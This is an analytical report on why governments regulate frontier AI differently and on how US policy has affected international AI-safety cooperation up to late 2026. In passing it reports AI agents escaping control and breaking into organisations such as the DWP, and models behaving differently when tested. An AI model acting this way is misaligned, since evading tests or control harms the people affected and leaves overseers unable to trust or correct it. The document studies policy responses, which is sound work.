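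Politicians in a democracy have a reason to respond to public fears, so you might expect the most worried countries to have the toughest laws. The best evidence comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covers surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, plus 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

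Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, tied with Italians for the highest share. The figure was 49 per cent in Australia, 45 in Canada, 39 in Britain, 29 in Germany, 28 in Japan and 19 in India. South Koreans were the least worried, at 16 per cent, yet their country has a frontier safety law and the United States has no federal one.

A second wave in 2026 did not change this. Pew surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May, and Americans separately (Pew Research Center, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries*, 2026). South Korea's figure was still only 18 per cent (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). But 76 per cent of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, so they are hardly indifferent to it.

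Pew's question is also a poor measure of worry about frontier AI, because someone can be relaxed about chatbots at work and still fear that companies will lose control of their most powerful models. A poll by the research company Public First for Politico measured this worry more directly. On 13–15 September 2026 it asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether AI was already advanced enough and development should pause, or whether work on stronger models should continue. The Ukrainian-language site IRTAFax reports that, depending on the country, between 45 and 51 per cent wanted a pause and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work to continue.

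Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, the Greek site Dnews reported. Germany is bound by the AI Act and Britain has no frontier law, which is again the opposite of what we would expect if public opinion drove policy, although a six-point gap is too small to explain much in either direction. The poll also took place days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it may partly reflect frightening news that week.

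Public support for regulation is also a poor guide to which governments regulate. A spring 2024 survey of 11 countries found that majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. Support was above 80 per cent in Britain and about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea. Yet Britain still has no such authority for frontier developers, while laws on frontier AI apply in both Italy and South Korea.

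Distrust of government may explain why worried people don't get AI rules in some countries, but it doesn't explain Singapore or India, where trust is high. Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* offers some support for the explanation in the United States, where only 31 per cent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. In Singapore the share was 81 per cent, but the government there also relies on voluntary guidance. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, and India has chosen not to pass an AI law for now.

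The strongest evidence that public concern is not enough to determine policy comes from the United States, where policy reversed while concern held steady. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 51 per cent in 2024, when an order required developers to report safety tests to the government, and 50 per cent in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

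Worry about AI may still matter when it becomes urgent enough to lose a politician votes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Trump had signed the White House Accord the week before the poll came out. In most countries, though, concern about AI is mixed with hope. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Governments that would rather not regulate can point to this finding.

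### Countries that were hit

Australia is the best evidence for the view that governments act after an AI system harms them. Its government was still defending the use of existing regulators in July 2026, but it promised a new regulator within two months of disclosing the Medicare breach. The same prime minister was in office throughout, and Australians were already among the most worried people in Pew's 2025 survey, so a new leader or a sudden change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the shift.

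Japan fits more loosely, since the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks was enough to make its ministers plan a larger role for their safety institute.

But the EU and South Korea both had their laws on frontier developers before the incidents of summer 2026, so governments evidently don't need an escaped agent to legislate. An incident doesn't guarantee a law either. American companies built the agents in the best-known cases, which gave Washington good reason to feel exposed, yet it responded with a voluntary accord.

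The incidents that affect a government do seem to influence what it fixes. Burnham responded to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) with checks on cyber defences, and Australia responded to OpenAI's late warning with plans for a reporting duty. Exposure to incidents therefore explains the timing and content of some recent changes much better than it explains each government's initial policy.

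### Legal habits and trained staff

Existing habits and institutions help explain why the EU wrote a long law about AI risk, China wrote rules about speech, and Congress has written very little. The EU already regulated products such as medical devices before they reached the market, so its officials naturally treated AI in a similar way. China's internet regulator had controlled online content for years before it turned to chatbots. In the United States, a bill has to get past the filibuster and then the president.

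Legal systems and government institutions explain less well whether a government binds developers at all. Japan and South Korea are neighbours with civil-law systems and strong economic ministries, and they passed AI laws within a few months of each other. South Korea included duties and fines in its law, while Japan asked companies to cooperate. Britain and Australia both have parliamentary governments and common-law systems, but only Australia has promised a regulator for frontier developers.

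Expertise also doesn't reliably lead to regulation. Britain has one of the best AI testing bodies in the world but no law on frontier models. The EU legislated first and appointed the scientific panel that advises on frontier models only in June 2026, almost two years after the AI Act came into force, according to Antena 3. Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the Act, complained that officials had aimed to pass it first and think about implementation later.

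Capacity is also partly a result of policy. Britain had no AI safety institute (AISI) in early 2023 and built one within the year because ministers decided to pay for it. AISI's expertise today can explain why companies want to work with it, but not why ministers created it. The former British minister Darren Jones complained in the same Antena 3 report that governments think in years rather than weeks or months. He is probably right, but nearly all governments are slow, so slowness can't explain why they chose different policies.

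### The race between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each fear that a binding slowdown would help the other. Trump gives this as his reason for opposing regulation, and Chinese officials presented Amodei's call for a slowdown as an American attempt to hold their country back, according to Social Europe. If rivalry drives policy, both governments can be expected to avoid rules that delay their best models, and so far they have, apart from a few interventions in particular releases.

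The rivalry should also make smaller countries careful. Antena 3 reported that many are waiting for the United States and China to set the direction through their own policies. They have commercial and military reasons to wait, but they aren't doing so out of admiration. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the EU.

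Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a different pattern of trust in 12 other, mostly middle-income countries. Pew asked 13,696 adults there the same question in 2026, and a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. The two sets of countries are different, so these figures don't show that China has gained on the EU. They do suggest that governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America would suffer less political damage at home for following Beijing than European governments would.

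Rivalry with China can't explain everything about American policy, because it was already intense under Biden. His administration restricted chip exports to China and still required American developers to report their safety tests. Trump faced the same rivalry but dropped the reporting requirement.

The American public doesn't seem to force this choice on its presidents either. In a Pew Research Center survey, a large minority of Americans (43 per cent) called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Trump's voters are more competitive, and almost half told Public First that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

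Outside the United States, this explanation fits the EU least well. The EU depends on American models and fears American trade retaliation, but its Commission is preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. Rivalry puts pressure on governments, but they can resist it.

### Presidents, prime ministers and the people around them

If leaders decide policy, policy should change when leaders change. The clearest example is January 2025, when Trump replaced Biden and within days revoked Biden's order on testing and reporting. It is rare for so many other possible causes to stay the same during such a change. The companies hadn't moved, public concern was flat, China was still the main rival and the constitution was the same.

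Trump brought his own opinions to office, but he also brought new agency heads, advisers from venture capital and a party with different donors. David Sacks reportedly influenced the June 2026 order, so it is hard to separate the president's own views from those of the people he chose to listen to.

Canada gives weaker support, because Trudeau's AI bill had already died when Carney took over and turned away from regulation.

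Policy can stay much the same when leaders change, as it has in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Burnham took office with little interest in AI, but within four months he was giving the institute more money. In Australia, by contrast, Albanese changed direction while still in office.

Leaders seem to matter most where their predecessors relied on executive power. Biden had imposed the reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could cancel it on his own. A new president of the European Commission couldn't do that to the AI Act, because the member states and the European Parliament would have to agree. Even the modest Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law. Institutions do most to explain the differences between governments here, because they determine how much of a country's policy a new leader can undo.

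### When an issue's moment comes

Political scientists have long asked why a problem that everyone knows about suddenly becomes urgent. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews in and around the US federal government about health and transport. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, because of new figures, a crisis or complaints about existing programmes.
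- In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years. The ones that last are technically workable and acceptable to the people who would have to support them.
- The political stream consists of the national mood, organised interests, and elections and changes of government.

Major change becomes likely when the streams join, a moment Kingdon called a "policy window". A pressing problem or a political change usually opens the window, and it tends to close quickly. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and reputation in a proposal, have to be ready to attach it to the problem before the window closes.

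Thomas Birkland looked more closely at crises in *After Disaster* (1997), which covered hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so it is difficult for officials to manage the news before others react. He called these events "potential" because many change nothing. Their effect depends a lot on whether organised groups are ready to use them and how hard others work to play them down.

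The DWP attack fits this definition well because it was sudden and hit an identifiable group, people who rely on state pensions and benefits. The Hugging Face breach was just as sudden, but few members of the public lost anything. The Medicare breach fails on one point, since OpenAI knew about it more than a month before the Australian public did. That delay became part of the scandal and made the event more damaging.

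The Accord in Washington and the cabinet committee in London followed similar but not identical news, which came in two waves. In September both capitals heard about Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and then signed the Accord before the end of the month. Burnham's committee came only at the end of November, after the DWP attack and AISI's letter.

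In Kingdon's terms, Washington had a problem and plenty of proposals in September, including a bipartisan bill and Amodei's plan, but the political stream was divided. Voters were worried and an election was near, but the president opposed regulation and most of his party's leaders followed him. The proposal that got through was a set of promises without legal force, which he could accept.

The politics were easier in London. Burnham had a large majority and a cabinet minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was willing to push for new policies. On 12 October, six weeks before the DWP attack, Narayan had given a speech called *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Other proposals were also nearly ready. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December, and AISI was preparing international standards to publish before the Miami G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office.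 The attack and the letter gave the government a reason to bring this work together under the prime minister.

The two results are also less different than they sound, because neither the Accord nor the committee places a legal duty on developers. Washington at least got six companies to accept dates for hiring auditors, while by early December the British government had mostly reorganised itself and asked others to agree to principles. Britain had a wider policy window than the United States but still didn't pass a frontier law. Kingdon's theory explains the burst of attention, but Britain's hopes for investment and its dependence on American companies probably better explain why it chose such a cautious measure.

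Australia fits both theories better. It had already worked on mandatory guardrails and shelved them, and a parliamentary committee was ready to demand more when an event with a clear victim affected the country. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) had warned that rapid progress on global rules might become possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing were too serious to ignore. The incidents of 2026 were perhaps too small to test this. They led one national government to change its position substantially, but they didn't produce a global agreement.

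Both theories are also easy to fit to events after the fact. Someone using Kingdon's can always explain a law's passage by an open window, and the lack of one by a missing stream. Kingdon was mainly explaining how issues reach the agenda, so his account is safer for describing why AI became urgent in autumn 2026 than for predicting what governments will do about it.

### Which explanations survive

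With only ten governments, comparing countries is not enough to tell six explanations apart. Several of the likely causes are also present at once in the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, one of the publics most worried about AI, the largest stake in the rivalry with China and a president who dislikes regulation. Looking at the United States alone therefore cannot show which of these causes matters most.

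The ten cases are also not independent, because all the governments reacted to the same incidents in 2026 and they copy one another. Most of the safety institutes followed the British example, and South Korean officials could study the EU's law before their own took effect. Changes within one country are therefore better evidence than rankings across countries, because more of the other conditions stay the same.

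On that evidence, the change of president best explains the reversal of American policy in 2025, and the Medicare breach best explains Australia's decision to regulate dangerous models. Institutions explain why American policy could change so much faster than European law. Rivalry and commercial interest are harder to test, but they explain why even governments that worry about AI, such as Britain's, hesitate to impose binding rules on AI companies.

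Public concern explains the differences least well. It can't account for the order in which countries have legislated, and American policy changed independently of it. It may become more important if voters start choosing candidates based on AI policy, which few Americans did in November. Legal tradition and administrative capacity mostly explain what a policy looks like and how well it works. The location of the companies matters most for what governments can do to them, so an American president has more power over frontier AI than any other Western leader, whether or not he wants to use it.

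## What has the American position done to international cooperation?

Since January 2025 the United States has refused to sign a summit statement, withheld its support from the leading international report on AI risks, voted against a UN scientific panel and asked G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The panel still has its 40 members, the report was still published, and the network of AI safety institutes still lists the United States as a member. But governments' joint work now focuses less on what developers must do and more on how to measure models and who gets to use them. American policy is part of the reason, but France, India and many developing countries wanted a broader agenda anyway.

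### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States took part. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a leaders' declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments among the summit's results. In the commitments, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. The companies chose those limits themselves and no law enforced them, but developers didn't agree to anything as strict at any later summit.

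France hosted the next summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Vice President JD Vance warned governments there against stifling AI with regulation. He also said that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. eWeek reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which about 60 countries signed, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Japan.

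The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. Vance objected to regulation in general. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text was vague on global governance and had too little on national security.

Their absence did limited harm to safety policy, because the statement was a non-binding pledge about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and contained no specific commitments for frontier developers. The change in the summit's agenda did more harm. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the meeting for turning to boosterism and abandoning the caution of the earlier summits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

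The French had planned a summit about investment and public benefit well before Trump took office, so safety would have had a smaller place in Paris under any American president. An opinion article in The Straits Times accepted that the French had set the tone, but it probably put too much blame on American pressure for pushing talk of risk and governance into side rooms.

The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as did China, Britain and dozens of other countries. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is weak evidence of a change in policy, since the declaration committed the administration to nothing it opposed. Switzerland is due to host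 the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### A network without "safety" in its name

The United States did as much as any other member to found the Network. The Biden administration hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the United States became its chair. China has never been a member of the Network, which consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

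The Network's main practical work is to make test results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model and get different answers if one gives it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. If a British tester reports that a model can break into a computer network and a Japanese tester says it can't, neither government knows whom to believe. In a first joint exercise in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tried common methods on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

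In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

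There is no public evidence that Washington demanded the new name, although it had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. Britain had dropped the word even before that. If the new name was a concession to Washington, it was a useful one, because the United States stayed in.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. They had just finished their first joint guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. The last matters for safety because a dangerous model can look harmless if a test doesn't bring out its full abilities. The members plan to work next on testing AI agents.

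The Seoul meeting also gives the best public clue to how far CAISSI, the American institute, still takes part. The guide builds on a document from NIST, CAISSI's parent body, so it still rests partly on American technical work. But while Singapore's institute published a paper for the meeting on testing whole AI systems, Canada's published one on what evaluators should disclose, and France's published one on what to test when money is short, AISI listed no American paper. With an acting director and a publication ban at home, CAISSI may have had nothing it was allowed to contribute. Institutes can also share findings privately, so a missing paper doesn't prove that CAISSI's scientists have stopped cooperating.

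### A report that Washington would not back

Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to an independent report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and housed the secretariat in its own institute. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit and the first full edition for the Paris summit. That edition named the US Commerce Department, among other bodies.

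The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, among them Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and the EU. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department gave no explanation.

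This refusal is harder to justify than the one in Paris. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy, so supporting it wouldn't have committed Washington to regulating anyone. The administration may have disliked the findings. It may also have refused out of habit, since it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

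The practical damage looks small, because the report reviews existing research, and scientists can read American research whether or not the American government approves. The political damage is a little larger. The report found that some models behave differently when they are being tested. A minister in another country who wants to act on that finding now has to explain why the country that makes most of those models wouldn't endorse the report.

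### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel will write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which governments can discuss at the dialogue. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the United States stayed away when the UN launched the dialogue that September, although Microsoft and Meta took part. Kratsios told the UN Security Council that month that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

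On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The EU, Australia, Canada and South Korea welcomed the panel in a joint speech. Britain also supported it but urged the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

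Washington's vote did not affect who sat on the panel. Two of the 40 members are American professors, chosen, like the rest, from more than 2,600 candidates. But the panel lacks a cooperative relationship with the government that knows most about American models.

The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, and the United States sent only working-level officials, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Participants in a later Brookings discussion were mildly positive about the session. Several thought the panel's preliminary report had broadened the UN's focus beyond helping poorer countries build AI to include safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

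In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A senior American delegation could not have changed the governments' priority, because for most UN members the urgent problem is having too little AI. A forum in which every state has a voice will reflect this whether or not Washington takes part.

The disagreement sharpened that autumn. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the Security Council. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and the shifting of responsibility onto international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological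 lead through monopoly. Yet two days after the briefing, Washington and Beijing announced their own channel for AI incidents. The United States objects more to discussing AI rules at the UN than to discussing AI risks with China.

In late November, a Russian resolution showed how easily other countries can use the space left by the United States. Its innocuous title referred to supporting the scientific panel and the dialogue, but the text also called for technology sharing and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported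 objections from the United States and the EU. The full assembly was due to consider the text in December.

In nine months, the UN went from near-unanimity about the panel to a split between the West and much of the rest of the world. The American boycott was only part of the cause. Many European governments would vote against almost anything Russia sponsored while its war in Ukraine continued, so a vote on Russia's text is a poor measure of support for the panel. Still, an American government that wanted the panel to succeed could have offered a better resolution, which the 117 countries that voted for the panel in February would have had reason to support.

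### What China offers instead

China has been making proposals for global AI governance since October 2023, when Xi Jinping launched an initiative calling for equal rights to develop AI and a larger role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In October 2026 Beijing added a "Xiong'an Vision" that favours UN-centred rules and more sharing of open-source AI with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

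A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. China appeals to those governments by offering them a seat, but it has made them few commitments. People at the Brookings discussion noted that the new organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more of an "optics exercise". They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

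Nothing in these proposals would make a Chinese laboratory test a dangerous model or report an escaped agent. China is gaining goodwill and the right to host the meetings, but so far it has written hardly any rules for frontier AI, so the common warning that American absence lets China write the rules is only partly right.

### The American chair of the G20

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, so it can shape the agenda as well as oppose proposals. By July it had "hollowed out" that agenda, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). On 1 September, as technology ministers gathered in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the meeting in person, and Elon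 Musk joined by video.

Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, explains that the G20's wording matters even though the group can't compel anyone, because officials cite it at home to justify what they do. A sentence against international oversight could therefore help a minister who wants to avoid regulating. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Washington hopes to prevent the creation of a similar international body for AI.

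Ministers reached a consensus the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six pillars: pro-innovation policy, opportunity, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment. Frontier safety is not among them, although Canada had said beforehand that it would argue for public trust and safety. This is probably the clearest case of the American position changing what an international meeting produced. The host chooses the agenda, and a group that works by consensus can't easily add topics the host leaves out.

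The United States, which is hosting the G20, has struggled to get its members to agree. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reported that foreign ministers failed to produce a joint text in October, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed on wars between participating countries. The leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December to discuss economic growth and security, according to Report.az's *Госдеп США назвал темы саммита лидеров G20 в Майами* (2026). Britain will have to raise its own AI safety proposal under those conditions.

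Washington cooperates with other countries on AI when it chooses the subject. Its Pax Silica initiative, launched in December 2025, is meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and had 24 signatories by June 2026. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and Australia, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Preventing theft could help safety in one respect, because developers cannot monitor stolen models, but it does not address harm a model might cause by itself.

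### Would a global body be slow, captured or useful to China?

Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, told the General Assembly in February that the UN should not dictate AI governance. She said the United States would not hand authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence in order to spread their surveillance, according to AP (2026).

Lovelace also complained that the UN had chosen the panel in a "non-transparent way". Other American officials argue that international rules would hold back the technology that economic and military strength will depend on.

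The charge that the panel is slow is largely true. World leaders agreed in principle to create it in September 2024, and its preliminary report appeared almost two years later. In that time, developers went from building chatbots to building agents that can break into real organisations. Any body that needs the consent of 193 governments will respond late to a problem that changes every few months.

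Some evidence also supports the worry about influence. Ukraine abstained in February because it objected to the panel's Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. North Korea's name on a resolution about AI and human rights is another reason for concern. And when the panel published its first report, a group of researchers including Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics specialist, argued that it hadn't established its independence.

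The best reply is that this is an argument against giving the UN power, which nobody has done. The panel only summarises research. Other members can outvote or contradict either Russia or China, and American scientists can contradict them more effectively with their government's help. By staying out, Washington makes the outcome it fears more likely. People at the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of progress.

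The administration has also used the argument to justify more than it supports. It is a reason to keep regulation away from the General Assembly, but not a good reason to withhold support from Bengio's report, which proposes no regulation, or to leave CAISI too weak to contribute much to a network made up almost entirely of America's partners.

### Which losses are real?

The best-documented loss is public test results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. CAISI's own reports stopped in June 2026. Governments without a strong institute of their own lose the most because they relied on results published by others.

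There are also fewer American technical staff after the departures from CAISSI, though how much this has hurt the Network can only be inferred. The lack of an American paper in Seoul is consistent with such harm but could have other causes.

Cooperation shows little sign so far of having lost funding. The Network's members pay for their own institutes, and CAISSI's budget is no smaller than it was under Biden. The UN is more exposed because the United States owes more than a fifth of its regular budget, but no report links missing American payments to delays in the AI panel's work. Washington has money for its own priorities and plans grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to track shipments of chips and minerals under Pax Silica.

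The effect on the agreements' legitimacy is harder to measure. Some fear that other governments or companies will take the agreements less seriously because of the missing signatures, but this has not been shown. The number of forums has grown, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that international efforts on AI and security broadened during 2025. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are converging on the most catastrophic dangers. However, much of its evidence consists of separate national laws and frameworks, which can reflect shared concerns without any cooperation between countries.

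Foreign testers' access to models has normally suffered least, because they negotiate it with the companies. AISI examined GPT-6 Astra in September without needing Washington's help. The exception was June's directive on Fable 5, which, as worded, also shut out foreign government testers. It lasted less than three weeks, but other governments noticed. According to Brookings, many of the countries that joined Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A government worried about losing that access has good reason not to back an AI safety agreement that Washington opposes.

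## Can other governments set safety standards without Washington?

Developers outside the United States and China make only about one in ten notable AI models, so if other governments regulate only the companies based in their own countries, their rules will cover very little frontier AI. They could also regulate the leading American companies by setting conditions for selling AI in Europe, but Washington has several ways to retaliate. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the most prominent attempt to bring these governments together, and Burnham is trying to do so without provoking Trump.

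### What Burnham is proposing

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Britain would use its year in charge of the G20 to seek global principles and standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Brussels and Beijing. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured.

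Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In a speech reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he said the G20 set up small working groups, which agreed on principles that each country then put into effect.

On 30 November he gave the plan a name and four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office published:

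- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could fairly easily make the principles on reporting and independent checks legally binding, since California already requires incident reports and Australia plans to require both reports and checks. The principle of human control is harder to make binding. AISI had just warned Burnham that current techniques might not keep much more capable systems under control, so a company could follow the best available practice and still lose control of its systems.

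Some people in the British government see the Compact as a two-stage plan, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr. Britain would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, many of which are already under discussion. A formal international agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries that want help making frontier models safe.

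The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea secured in Seoul in 2024, are a precedent for the company-run stage. Of the 16 companies listed in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, nine were American, one was Chinese, and six came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments covered the main American developers without a treaty, but the government in Washington was sympathetic at the time.

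The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce much on AI safety. The agenda has no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate now that Trump has invited Russia. British officials plan to raise the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico he expected something very general from the summit, such as a speech. In his experience, negotiators meet in December or January and again in March to settle what leaders will try to agree on.

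The leaders are due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AI will have to compete for attention with Britain's other possible priorities, which Reuters reported include public debt and reform of the international financial system.

### Too vague or too slow?

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a lot of work. Burnham and his team were still working on them the weekend before he presented them to MPs. One Labour MP called the British approach a mess and claimed that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. The problem predates November. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should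 go and which risks they should address.

Some vagueness is normal a year before a summit, and a detailed draft might only have given the White House more to reject. The timetable is a more serious weakness, since Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles in under five months. If that rate still holds, models will be able to complete tasks more than five times as long by the Manchester summit as they could when he spoke.

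Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years. Some simple company-run standards may therefore be the only part of the plan that can be ready before the Manchester summit.

The G20 is also an awkward place to negotiate. The American presidency reduced its 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, so Burnham may have to create the small groups he wants. In September the members' technology ministers endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* presented as a win for Washington. Britain could avoid these problems by relying on existing bodies, such as AISI.

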